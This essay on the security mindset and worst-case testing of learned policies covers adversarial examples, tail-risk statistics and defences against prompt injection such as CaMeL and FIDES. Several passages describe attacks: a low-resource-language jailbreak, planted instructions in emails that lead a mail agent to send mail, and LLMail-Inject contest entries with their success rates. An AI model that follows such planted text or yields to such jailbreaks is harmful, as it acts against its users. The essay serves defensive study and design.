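# The security mindset and worst-case testing for learned policies

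## Learned policies and how they are usually tested

A learned policy is a trained model that maps what it observes to an action or some other output. A training process, rather than a programmer, determines this mapping by adjusting the model's weights, which may number in the billions, until its outputs score well. Developers usually judge the result by an average, such as the share of test cases it gets right. Worst-case testing instead looks for the input that does the most harm, however unlikely it may be. The practice comes from computer security, where engineers cultivate the security mindset, the habit of asking how someone could make a system fail and which assumptions its safety depends on.

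A program that plays Go is a simple example of a learned policy. It observes a board position and returns a move. A driving controller in a simulator observes camera images and the car's speed many times a second, and returns a steering angle and a brake pressure. A language-model agent that handles mail observes text: its owner's instructions, the messages in the inbox, and the results of its own earlier steps. It returns more text, some of which the surrounding software executes as commands, such as a command to send a reply. The agent usually picks its words by a weighted random draw, so the same inbox can lead to different actions on different runs. Nobody can reliably predict from the weights of any of these policies what it will do in a situation it has not encountered, so one has to run the policy to find out.

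### The held-out test

Developers usually test a learned policy on held-out data. They collect examples, set some aside, train the model on the rest and then score it on the ones set aside. The separation matters because a large model can memorise its training examples, and a score on memorised examples doesn't predict how well it will do on new ones. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, a post for the AI company DeepMind, called held-out testing the prevailing practice in machine learning and noted that it measures average-case performance.

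When a policy acts over time, its actions partly determine what it observes next, so developers score whole runs, such as fresh games against a pool of opponents or drives along roads the simulator has just generated. For a mail agent, they might replay a few thousand old messages and have people judge what it did with each. Either way, the result is one number, such as a win rate or the share of messages handled correctly.

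If the test cases are drawn at random from the same distribution as the inputs the policy will meet, the average test score approaches the true average as the sample grows, whatever goes on inside the model. This guarantee also requires that whatever produces the inputs does so without regard to where the policy is weak, a condition that people who quote test scores seldom mention. Rain meets this condition, for example, because it falls on a road whether or not a car's camera works poorly in rain.

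A test score can stop predicting how a policy performs in use when circumstances change. For example, a car trained with one camera may drive worse with another, but testing it on a fresh sample from the new camera makes the score accurate again. A larger random sample does not solve the problem when someone picks inputs because the policy fails on them. A fault that would appear once in ten million random inputs appears every time for a person who knows how to produce it.

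Training has the same gap. In their lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) point out that the usual procedure minimises expected loss over a distribution of examples and takes no account of an adversary. They argue that the vulnerability of the finished models should surprise nobody, since developers optimised for average performance and assumed that robustness to attack would follow.

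### Inputs that somebody went looking for

Spam filters faced this problem early. Biggio and Roli, in *Wild Patterns* (2018), date the study of such attacks to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam message could get it past a simple filter while keeping it readable. Spammers had reason to study the filter, so the spam it later received depended on how it worked. When filters analysed the text of messages, spammers moved the text into images, and when filters began to extract text from images, spammers added noise to them.

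From 2013, researchers reported the same thing in image recognition, where they called it adversarial examples. These are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets them wrong. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017, first released in 2013) changed the grey levels of a handwritten "3" until a classifier labelled it a "7", although the image only weakly resembled a 7.

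Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that deep networks can mislabel a picture after a change too small to notice. They froze the weights of a trained network, chose a wrong label *l*, and searched for the smallest change *r* to a picture *x* that made the network assign *l* to *x* + *r* while keeping every pixel within its legal range. The search adjusts the picture, whereas ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a picture. An exact solution is generally out of reach, so they used a standard optimisation routine to find an approximate one. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals, with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, but the network labelled every one in the paper's illustration an ostrich.

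Szegedy and colleagues also experimented with handwritten digits. One of their networks misclassified only 1.54 percent of the held-out digits. Random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable left accuracy at 51 percent, while changes found by deliberate search, about one sixteenth as strong, reduced it to zero. The held-out score was accurate, even though the network failed on inputs very close to practically every digit. They suggested that such inputs may be so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet lie near almost every input in the set. They acknowledged that they did not deeply understand how often these inputs occur.

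Researchers have still not settled the matter. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, listed mitigating adversarial examples as a challenge that needs more work in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) concerns the same phenomenon in a common type of image network.

These models only assign labels, but policies that take actions have the same problem. Kohli and colleagues reported on agents that matched human performance, on average, at navigating three-dimensional mazes. A deliberate search found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents almost always failed to reach the goal. Random sampling had almost never produced such a maze.

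Attacks on language models often need only ordinary language. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, using mostly English examples, and finds that it refuses nearly all of a held-out set of such requests, also in English. A user then translates one of them into a less common language. The model may comply, because it learned the language from its general training data but saw hardly any refusal examples in it. NIST describes a family of jailbreaks that work this way, using inputs that the safety training didn't cover but that the model can still handle. The developer can add the missing language to the refusal training, but other users will try other kinds of input.

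The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but more often the victim in a prompt injection, where a third party plants text in material that an agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. NIST attributes this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through one channel. For example, a user's request to summarise a message reaches the model as part of the same text as the message itself.

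*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public contest built around this weakness. A simulated user asked a mail assistant to summarise recent messages or answer a question about them, and contestants wrote one of those messages. They succeeded if the assistant called its send-mail tool with the contents they wanted and the defences did not flag the message. One successful entry was a chatty note from a supposed colleague who urgently needed a confirmation sent, was in trouble with the boss, and promised pizza and beer in return, although the user had not asked the assistant to act on correspondents' requests.

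The contest drew 839 participants and 461,640 attempts. Of 208,095 distinct messages, only about 3,000 both triggered the tool and escaped the defences. The organisers then replayed contest attacks against models that had not been part of the contest. Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, had an attack success rate below 5 percent on earlier benchmarks but 32 percent on these attacks. GPT-5 mini had an attack success rate of 47 percent on them.

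The design of the earlier benchmarks helps explain the gap. They typically held 100 to 1,000 attacks on fixed templates, so they were effectively held-out tests, and their scores averaged over the kinds of attack their designers thought to include. Newer models have done better but are not immune. Of 500 new attacks that the organisers generated from a catalogue of successful techniques, 90 succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2.

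### White-box and black-box access

How hard it is to find a bad input depends partly on what the attacker can see. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and internals, and can calculate how each small change to an input would shift the output. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" used this kind of access to find small changes that made a network classify images as ostriches. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and see the outputs. NIST calls the range in between "gray-box", which includes knowing a model's architecture but not its weights.

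Few outsiders have white-box access to a commercial system, so NIST treats black-box attacks as more practical. Testers still assume white-box access because it represents the best-informed attacker they could face. Biggio and Roli use it as the setting for a worst-case evaluation, and they caution that even a black-box attacker knows something about the system. For example, anyone who attacks a malware detector knows that it detects malware, and can guess a good deal about its training data from that.

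Keeping a classifier's weights secret gives limited protection. Biggio and colleagues tested this on classifiers that detect malicious PDF files by counting keywords. Their simulated attacker could add keywords to a file but not remove any. With full knowledge of a linear classifier, the attacker got malicious files past it almost every time, after as few as 5 to 10 additions. In other runs, the attacker knew only the type of classifier and the features it used. The attacker collected 100 separate files, labeled them with the target classifier's outputs, trained a substitute classifier on them, and modified malicious files to evade the substitute. These files got past the real classifier only slightly less often.

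Szegedy and colleagues found that attacks can partly transfer to another network even without any queries to it. They trained networks on separate halves of a set of digits, then altered test digits to make one network misclassify them. With the original, barely visible distortion, a network trained on the other half had an error rate of 5.9 percent on these digits. Amplifying the distortion to 0.1 raised the rate to 43 percent, compared with 2.7 percent for random noise of the same strength. The attack is less effective against the second network, but an attacker who can make many attempts may still succeed.

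### A mail assistant

An imaginary mail assistant illustrates most of these points. It reads a million messages a day across the mailboxes of its operator's many customers. It summarises messages, answers questions about them, replies to routine ones and tidies up stored files. It can send mail and delete files without asking anyone first.

Each customer gives the assistant instructions, but anyone else can put text in front of it by emailing the customer, including employers, shops, newsletters and strangers. The sender may not have written the text, since a trusted colleague may forward a stranger's message or attach a document from elsewhere. Abdelnabi and colleagues point to a vulnerability that Microsoft registered in 2025 for a prompt injection by email. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, an October 2026 article in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that the security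 vendor Barracuda found phishing messages with hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant. In the sample Barracuda described, the sender's address was the same as the recipient's. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

Most people who write to the assistant have black-box access at best. An outsider who emails someone else's assistant may never learn what it did with the message, but anyone can become a customer, write to their own mailbox and watch what the assistant does. An attacker could have white-box access if the operator had built the assistant on a model with public weights, or if the attacker worked for the operator.

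For this assistant, a failure is a message that leads it to send mail or delete a file when the customer neither asked for that action nor gave a standing instruction that covers it. The message can contain a thief's hidden instruction, or it can be a harmless note from a colleague asking the human reader to delete the old version of a document. If a customer jailbreaks the assistant to send fraudulent mail, that counts as misuse rather than a failure, because the customer asked for the action.

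The definition also excludes misleading summaries, although one of the dangers Barracuda described was hidden text that makes an assistant present a phishing message as legitimate or urgent. An operator would have to watch for such summaries separately. She would also have to track how useful the assistant is, since one that never sends or deletes anything never fails by this definition.

Before launch she would probably test the assistant on a sample of archived mail and count its failures. The sample would be realistic in most respects, with the usual mix of invoices, meeting requests and advertising. But people wrote those messages before the assistant existed, so nobody could have written them to exploit its weaknesses. Mail that arrives some months after launch may well be different, and she can't sample it in advance.

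## What the security mindset asks of a designer

The operator of the mail assistant can't sample the messages that attackers will write after launch, so she has to reason about them. Security engineers do this routinely, using two skills that are both often called the "security mindset". The first is imagining attacks. The second is redesigning a system so that its safety depends on fewer assumptions, which reduces the number of attacks they have to consider.

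### Imagining attacks

The security specialist Bruce Schneier began *The Security Mindset* (2008) with a toy ant farm. The box held a card instead of ants. The buyer wrote an address on the card, and the company posted the ants there. Schneier's friend was surprised that ants came by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone whose address he wrote down. He reacted similarly to SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership. He thought of painting it on somebody else's valuables and then calling the police.

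Schneier wrote that good engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. He thought the second habit was harder to teach than cryptography or safecracking, but he praised a university course that tried. One of its students had collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, and asked whether a thief could do the same.

In *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* (2008), a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten explained why ants sent to the wrong address would bother a security engineer even though they do little harm. An attacker can sometimes combine several harmless failures into a serious one, and it is hard to tell in advance which ones will matter. For example, companies used to send automated mail from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did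 not own. Somebody registered the domain and began to receive the replies, including bounced messages that contained bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A company could have avoided this by working out what might arrive there, or by refusing on principle to use a domain it didn't control. The principle protects even people who would never have thought of the bank statements.

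Some of Felten's readers replied that good engineers already do all this. One said he models failures as deliberate attacks even when nobody is attacking. Another gave a case where engineering and security thinking differ. Some file formats mark the start and end of an attachment with a random 32-byte string, and a programmer can reasonably ignore the chance that the attachment contains the same string. But if the program builds the string from the machine's identifier and the time of day, someone who knows both can predict the string and write a file that contains it.

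Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography, a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, because a leaked key is much easier to replace than a leaked design. The mail assistant's operator should likewise assume that attackers know its tools, its standing instructions and how any filter works. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) make much the same assumption in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Their attacker knows the whole design, including the defence, but cannot change the model's weights or the software that enforces the rules.

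### Removing assumptions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, considers imagining attacks the easier half of the skill. He calls it "ordinary paranoia" in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The dialogue's main example is a computer that checks passwords.

An ordinary paranoid worries that somebody will read the password file, so he hides it in a protected part of the disk. Then he encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. Coral, the security professional in the dialogue, objects that if a computer can decrypt the file to check a login, it can also decrypt it for an attacker who tricks it. Hiding seven keys in seven places adds little security, because the chances of finding them are not independent. An attacker who has read two keys has probably found a way to read the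 whole disk.

Coral's solution is to store a one-way hash of each password instead of the password itself. The hash is the result of a calculation that is easy to run but infeasible to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer runs the same calculation on what she typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the file still has no password to type. The system's safety no longer depends on keeping the file private, though the designer would still do so in case the hash has a hidden weakness.

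The designer still has to assume that nobody can reverse the hash. But specialists have attacked the standard hash functions for years, while she may be the only person who has ever examined her file-hiding routines. Amber, the other character, suspects that Coral is doing the same kind of thing as ordinary paranoid people, only more cleverly. Coral concedes that the categories are fuzzy.

Coral offers an exercise, with little confidence that it will work. The designer writes down why she thinks the system is safe, using factual statements without words like "enough" or "too hard", and asks whether she believes each one. "Nobody can guess a password" might become two statements, that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. The limit on guesses assumes that the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, that the attacker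 gives up within a month, and that there are fewer than 300,000 simultaneous connections. These figures allow about 780 billion guesses. Fifty bits means about 1.1 quadrillion equally likely passwords, so using every guess on one account would give an attacker roughly a 1 in 1,400 chance of success. The designer can then argue about whether 300,000 connections is realistic, which is more useful than arguing about whether passwords are "hard to guess".

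A designer with the security mindset also takes small faults seriously. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, treat any bug that could crash it as a critical security hole. An ordinary paranoid would first ask whether the crash lets anyone steal data, but Coral argues that the crash has already proved the designer wrong about how the code works, so the designer can't say what else it might do. Suppose a newsletter contains the words "answer in rhyme" and the mail assistant produces a rhyming summary. Nobody has lost anything, but the operator has learned that a stranger's text can steer her system.

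### Rare inputs and deliberate search

Yudkowsky argues for this extra care by counting inputs. Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input, or 8,000 bits. There are 2^8000 possible inputs, about 10^2400. If 10^100 of these make the program misbehave, only one input in 10^2300 is bad. A program that received a billion random inputs a second would take about 10^2291 seconds, on average, to meet a bad one, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Neither random testing nor random use would ever trigger the fault, but someone who understood the program might find a bad input in an afternoon.

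Amber takes this to mean that the programmer is trying to outwit a clever enemy. Coral corrects her, saying that the optimisation matters more than the adversary. Any process that systematically favours inputs that cause trouble makes an estimate based on random inputs unreliable, even if nobody means harm. Suppose a marketing firm tries thousands of subject lines and keeps the ones that the mail assistant puts at the top of its summaries. The firm only wants customers, but it is searching for text that steers the assistant. Whether the same reasoning applies to training an AI system's values is a separate dispute.

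The calculation shows that random inputs will miss the bad ones, but it doesn't prove that a searcher will find them. Yudkowsky writes only that an intelligent adversary "may be able to", and his own password example shows that a searcher can fail. Some input produces the stored hash, but if the password is long and random, an attacker can't find that input even with full knowledge of the hash function, because a wrong guess gives no hint about whether the next one is closer.

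So the argument's force depends on whether the system gives a searcher information to guide the search. Learned policies usually do. Szegedy and colleagues could calculate which small changes to a picture would push their network towards a wrong label. Contestants attacking the mail assistant in LLMail-Inject had less information, but they could see how far each attempt got and adjust the next one. Experiments like these are the evidence that searchers succeed against learned policies, and the counting argument explains why a held-out test would not have revealed the weakness.

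### Filters, and why the database cure does not transfer

A designer who imagines attacks on the mail assistant will naturally think of a filter. The operator collects examples of planted instructions, trains a classifier to recognise them and blocks any message it flags. The filter will stop some attacks, but the assistant is safe only if every message that gets past it is harmless, and attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. The filter may itself be a language model that planted text can mislead. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests in which attackers who could adapt to such defences got past most of them.

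Web developers had a similar problem and largely solved it. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types into a query, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL and make the database run it. This attack is called SQL injection. Developers prevent it with parameterised queries, in which they fix the structure of the query in advance and the database treats the visitor's text only as a value to look up or store. Developers don't have to recognise malicious text, because the database won't run any of the visitor's text as SQL.

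In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned developers not to expect a fix for prompt injection equivalent to the one for SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, explained that a database engine handles instructions and data differently, while a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to favour its owner's instructions, or mark which passages are data, but the underlying technology still doesn't distinguish instructions from data. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

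He recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant that a less privileged person can persuade to misuse its powers. The developer should use ordinary software to limit what the model can do, and may have to give up on using a language model for the job if the remaining risk is intolerable. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, a stranger can't delete a customer's files, so a model reading the stranger's message shouldn't be able to either.

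### Keeping strangers' text away from decisions

Several groups have turned this idea into working designs. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the principle these designs share, which is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. One way to ensure this is for the agent to fix its actions before it reads any untrusted text. If a customer asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the agent commits to reading the calendar and then sending one email to the boss's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can alter the body of the email, but it can't add a second email or change the recipient.

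A stricter version, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich developed this into a system called CaMeL in "Defeating prompt injections by design" (2025). In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a short program that carries out the customer's request. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and who may read it, and checks this record before letting a tool act.

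Microsoft researchers built a related system, FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe in detail. Suppose a customer asks the mail assistant to summarise her three newest messages and send the summary to her manager. FIDES would handle it roughly as follows:

1. The planning model reads the customer's request, which the software labels as trusted, and asks for the tool that reads mail.
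2. The software fetches the messages, labels their text as untrusted and stores it in memory under a name such as "#read_emails_0". The planning model sees the name but not the text.
3. The planning model asks an isolated model, which has no tools, to summarise whatever is stored under that name. The software stores the summary under another name and labels it untrusted too.
4. The planning model asks the software to send the stored summary to the manager, whose address it takes from the customer's request.
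5. The software checks that only trusted text influenced the decision to send and the choice of recipient, and that the manager is allowed to read the contents. If so, it sends the message.

If one of the messages says to forward the customer's mail to a thief, only the isolated model reads it, and that model can't send anything. But it can still give the manager a false or empty summary.

Some requests are harder because the right action depends on what a message says. A customer may want the assistant to check her inbox for a meeting request and add any meeting it finds to her calendar. FIDES can restrict the isolated model to answering yes or no, and show that answer to the planning model. A stranger can still influence the answer, but it is hard to convey an instruction to delete files through a yes or no. The isolated model could also choose from a short list of actions, such as scheduling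 a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the message. An attacker might then trigger an unwanted action on the list, so the operator should leave off anything they wouldn't let a stranger do.

These designs let the operator rely on ordinary software instead of needing the language model to resist every planted instruction. The software must label text correctly, and Narisetty and colleagues point out that this is easy to get wrong. For example, a customer may paste a stranger's text into her request, and the software will then treat that text as trusted. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that a reply to an attacker's message can leak information without any unauthorised action. The customer asked for the reply, but planted text may get the assistant to hide private details in it using invisible characters, which she could miss even if she approves every outgoing message.

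### What the designs stop, and the tasks they lose

Researchers usually measure these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office, travel, banking and chat tasks while exposed to planted text meant to divert it. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks, against 84 percent for an undefended agent, and no injection covered by its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used almost three times as much text as the undefended agent, which makes it slower and more expensive to run.

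Costa and colleagues ran the benchmark's strongest standard attack against several agents built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The attack succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent. It succeeded 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks switched off, because the planning model could still read untrusted text. With the checks on, the benchmark's automatic scoring recorded three successful injections, but the researchers discounted all three after inspecting them by hand. An ordinary agent with the same kind of checks also had no successful injections, but it completed far fewer tasks in most settings. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

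| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace, including mail | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Some of these losses come from the model mishandling the stored names, and FIDES did better with o1, a stronger reasoning model. Others are by design, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the checks exist to prevent. The mail assistant would likewise be unable to carry out requests such as "do whatever my accountant's email asks".

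An independent test found a larger drop in task completion from CaMeL's policy checks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two recent models. The checks cut the share of completed runs from 67 to 37.5 percent with GPT-5.2 and from 71 to 37.5 percent with MiMo-v2.5. The sample is small, and the margins of error exceed 20 points, but another group's system showed a similar drop on the Slack tasks, from 15 of 21 to 8, when the group turned its policies on.

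With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished. But Garby and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the benchmark's banking attacks need an action that would never appear in a plan for the customer's request, such as a payment when the customer asked for a summary of transactions. Planning before reading normally defeats those attacks without further checks. In one exception, with the checks off, the privileged model was asked to follow a file's instructions precisely and wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents again determined which action was taken.

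Garby and colleagues also found errors in how CaMeL tracks information. Suppose a program sets a marker to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if the customer's balance is below some threshold. When the balance is high, the program leaves the marker unchanged, so CaMeL still treats it as public, even though it reveals that the balance is not below the threshold. Garby and colleagues avoid such errors with a small programming language for agents and a computer-checked proof that it tracks information correctly. Their own agent completed 75 percent of the banking runs with GPT-5.2, and across three models it resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs.

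In both failures, the agent was asked to pay a bill by following instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent can declare untrusted data acceptable for a particular purpose, and it had done so in both cases. Garby and colleagues could block the attack by removing this option, but then the agent couldn't pay any bill from a file. The language and its proof don't help here, because only someone who knows what the bill should say can tell the genuine file from the false one.

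Narisetty and colleagues' main complaint is that most of these results come from attacks written before the defence existed. They ran a small, harder test on Progent, a system that checks each tool call against rules about what the task requires. On a small open model, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and an attack they wrote specifically against it did no better, at 2.6 percent. However, they tried only one hand-written attack template on one weak model, and they say the result doesn't establish that such designs withstand a determined attacker.

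### Whether a flaw needs a demonstration

Some working security people think that talk of assumptions misses the most important part of their work. They have a rude slogan, roughly that anyone who claims a flaw should bring a proof of concept (a working demonstration) or leave. They have good reason to ask for one, because anyone can list ways a system might fail, and people remember the warnings that came true and forget the rest, so those who warn often gain an undeserved reputation for foresight. A demonstration also shows what resources an attack takes and what the attacker gains, which an engineer facing a hundred possible flaws needs to know to decide what to fix first.

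But security teams don't always require a working exploit before they treat a fault as a security problem, and they have good reason not to. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, regularly issues security updates for crashes that show signs of memory corruption, where a program has written data in the wrong place. Mozilla says in its notices that it presumes somebody could exploit at least some of these faults with enough effort. Engineers have seen many similar errors turn out to be exploitable, and they understand how. The misplaced data can overwrite an address that determines what the program runs next.

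A theoretical argument can also be reason enough to prepare for an attack that nobody has demonstrated. By 2006, cryptographers were holding a conference on ciphers that could resist quantum computers, because they had a mathematical argument that a large enough quantum computer would break the ciphers in common use. At that point, the most a quantum computer had done with the relevant algorithm was factor 15.

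Much of the dispute is about who has made the claim. Someone who says that a particular message will make the assistant delete files should be able to produce that message. The claim that no message will do so is much larger, and a sceptic can reasonably doubt it without having an exploit, provided that similar claims have often turned out to be false.

Machine learning does have a record of this kind for inputs that somebody has deliberately chosen. It runs from early spam filters through image classifiers to Meta SecAlign, which did much worse against the LLMail-Inject attacks than on earlier benchmarks. An operator who hears that a new filter stops prompt injection has good reason to assume that someone will get past it. The record is weaker than Mozilla's in one respect, because engineers can trace how a memory error gives an attacker control, but nobody can yet explain in comparable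 detail why one planted sentence works on a model and another doesn't. That makes it hard to judge whether an oddity like the rhyming summary is the start of something serious. There is much less experience to support predictions about which goals a future system will acquire in training, so it is more reasonable to demand a demonstration for those.

Developers may not use the experience they have. People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but by David C's account attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites used databases and few had dealt with the risk. It took a decade of breaches to make safe queries the default. He fears a similar wave of attacks now that companies are building language models into most of their applications.

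## Average-case, tail and worst-case risk

An operator who expects attacks on her mail assistant must choose which version to launch, and which one looks safest depends on how she measures risk. She can use the average loss, the loss on the worst small share of ordinary messages, or the largest loss that any message in a given set can cause.

### Three ways to measure risk

Each measure starts from a loss *L*(*x*), a number for how badly the policy does on an input *x*. The loss might be the money that a mistake costs. If all that matters is whether the policy fails, *L*(*x*) can be the probability of failure on *x*, because the policy's behavior is partly random. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) treat chance the same way in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, a DeepMind paper on testing trained agents. Their tester chooses the starting situation but can't control or see the randomness in the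 agent and its surroundings.

Average-case risk is the expected loss when inputs come from a distribution *D*:

E[*L*(*x*)], for *x* drawn from *D*

Average-case risk is the average loss per input, weighted by how often each input occurs. A score on held-out data estimates it.

Tail risk concerns the worst inputs that *D* produces. One measure of it is a high quantile, which people in finance call value at risk. For a level α, such as 0.999, it is:

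VaR(α) = the smallest *t* for which Pr[*L*(*x*) ≤ *t*] ≥ α

In words, at least 99.9 percent of inputs cost no more than this. Conditional value at risk is the mean loss beyond that point:

CVaR(α) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR(*u*) d*u*, with *u* running from α to 1

In words, it is the average loss over the worst 0.1 percent of inputs.

Worst-case risk is the largest loss over a set *S*:

max *L*(*x*), over all *x* in *S*

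In words, it is the loss on the most harmful input in the set, however unlikely that input is.

Suppose that, of a million messages the assistant handles in a day, 998,000 cost nothing, 1,990 cost $1 each and 10 cost $10,000 each. The average loss is about 10 cents a message. The 99.9 percent quantile is $1, and the mean over the worst 0.1 percent is about $101. If the ten most expensive mistakes cost ten times as much, the quantile would still be $1 but the mean over the worst 0.1 percent would rise to about $1,001, which is a good reason to prefer that mean to the quantile. The largest loss that day is $10,000, but the operator can't infer from the day's messages the largest loss that a message could cause.

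The average and both tail measures are defined over a distribution of inputs, while the maximum is defined over a set. As α approaches 1, CVaR approaches the largest loss among inputs that *D* can produce, which can still be lower than the largest loss in the set. For example, if *D* describes archived mail, it may give no weight to the messages that attackers will write.

A worst-case claim needs a stated set of inputs to be meaningful. For an image classifier given a photograph of a dog, if the set contains only that photograph, the worst case is the same as the ordinary result. If the set contains every possible picture and "dog" is still counted as the right answer, an attacker can substitute a photograph of a cat, and every sensible classifier fails. Useful sets lie between these extremes. Mądry and colleagues list several, including a limit on how much each pixel may change, a limit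 on the total change, and small rotations and shifts. They say the choice depends on the problem. Choosing a set is harder for text, because adding the word "not" is a tiny change that can reverse an instruction. When a vendor says that no message makes the assistant delete files, the operator should ask whether that covers only the messages in the vendor's test set or every message a stranger could send.

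Image researchers usually combine a distribution with a set. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, call the result the expected adversarial loss:

E[max *L*(*x* + δ, *y*)], with the maximum over all δ in Δ, for (*x*, *y*) drawn from *D*

Here *y* is the correct label and Δ is the set of changes that the attacker may make. The formula gives the average loss over ordinary pictures after the attacker makes the most damaging change in Δ to each one. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the model still labels correctly after the worst permitted change. Szegedy and colleagues' digit network, for example, had a robust accuracy of zero even for very small changes.

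Nobody can try every change in such a set, so testers search for the worst one. Pintor (2025) cautions in the workshop slides *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarking of Machine Learning Models for Real-World Deployments* that a failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists. Published robust accuracies are therefore usually upper limits on the true values.

### How much a clean random test proves

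Suppose a policy fails on a share *p* of the inputs from some distribution, and a tester runs it on *n* independent random inputs. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If that chance is below 5 percent, a tester who sees no failures can rule out *p* with 95 percent confidence. The borderline value of *p* follows in two steps:

1. Set (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and take logarithms, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3.
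2. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

If the mail assistant handles 3,000 archived messages without a failure, the operator can therefore be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000. At a million messages a day, that still allows almost 1,000 failures a day. To show a rate below 10^-8, the operator would need about 300 million trials without a failure, which is 300 days of mail. Someone would also have to check what the assistant did with each message. A single failure during the run would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

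Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company that believes one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company should deploy its car only if the car has fewer than one such accident per 100 million miles. They say reasonable confidence would require at least 100 million miles of test driving. By the calculation above, 100 million miles would fall well short of 95 percent confidence, because a car exactly at the threshold would drive that far without an accident about 37 percent of the time. The company would need 300 million miles, which would take one car driving nonstop at 30 miles an hour more than 1,100 years.

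Tests are easier to run in simulation, but the same arithmetic applies. Uesato and colleagues trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling. A typical one fell in about 1 of every 110,000 episodes, so a tester would need over 300,000 random episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more episodes than the whole of training used. Finding and counting such failures with fewer episodes requires something other than plain random sampling.

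The 3/*n* bound holds only if the trials are independent and come from the distribution the policy will encounter in use, and if the tester notices every failure. Even then, it limits only the average failure rate, so a policy that passes may still fail almost every time on some rare input. Kohli and colleagues described maze agents that failed in this way.

### Repeated attempts

The same calculation works for an attacker, who wants to see a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is:

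1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.001 and *k* = 1,000, the attacker's chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. The chance is about 10 percent with 100 attempts and 95 percent with 3,000. An assistant that resists 99.9 percent of attempts is therefore likely to fail against anyone willing to send a thousand emails, which costs almost nothing. An attack success rate is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the number of attempts.

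The formula can mislead when attempts aren't independent. Suppose every attack message works one time in 1,000, depending on the assistant's random draw. An attacker who sends the same message 1,000 times then has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Now suppose instead that one message in 1,000 always works and the rest never do. Resending a failed message never helps, so the attacker has to write new ones, but once he finds one that works, he can use it on every customer. A tester who sent each message once would measure the same success rate, 0.1 percent, in both cases.

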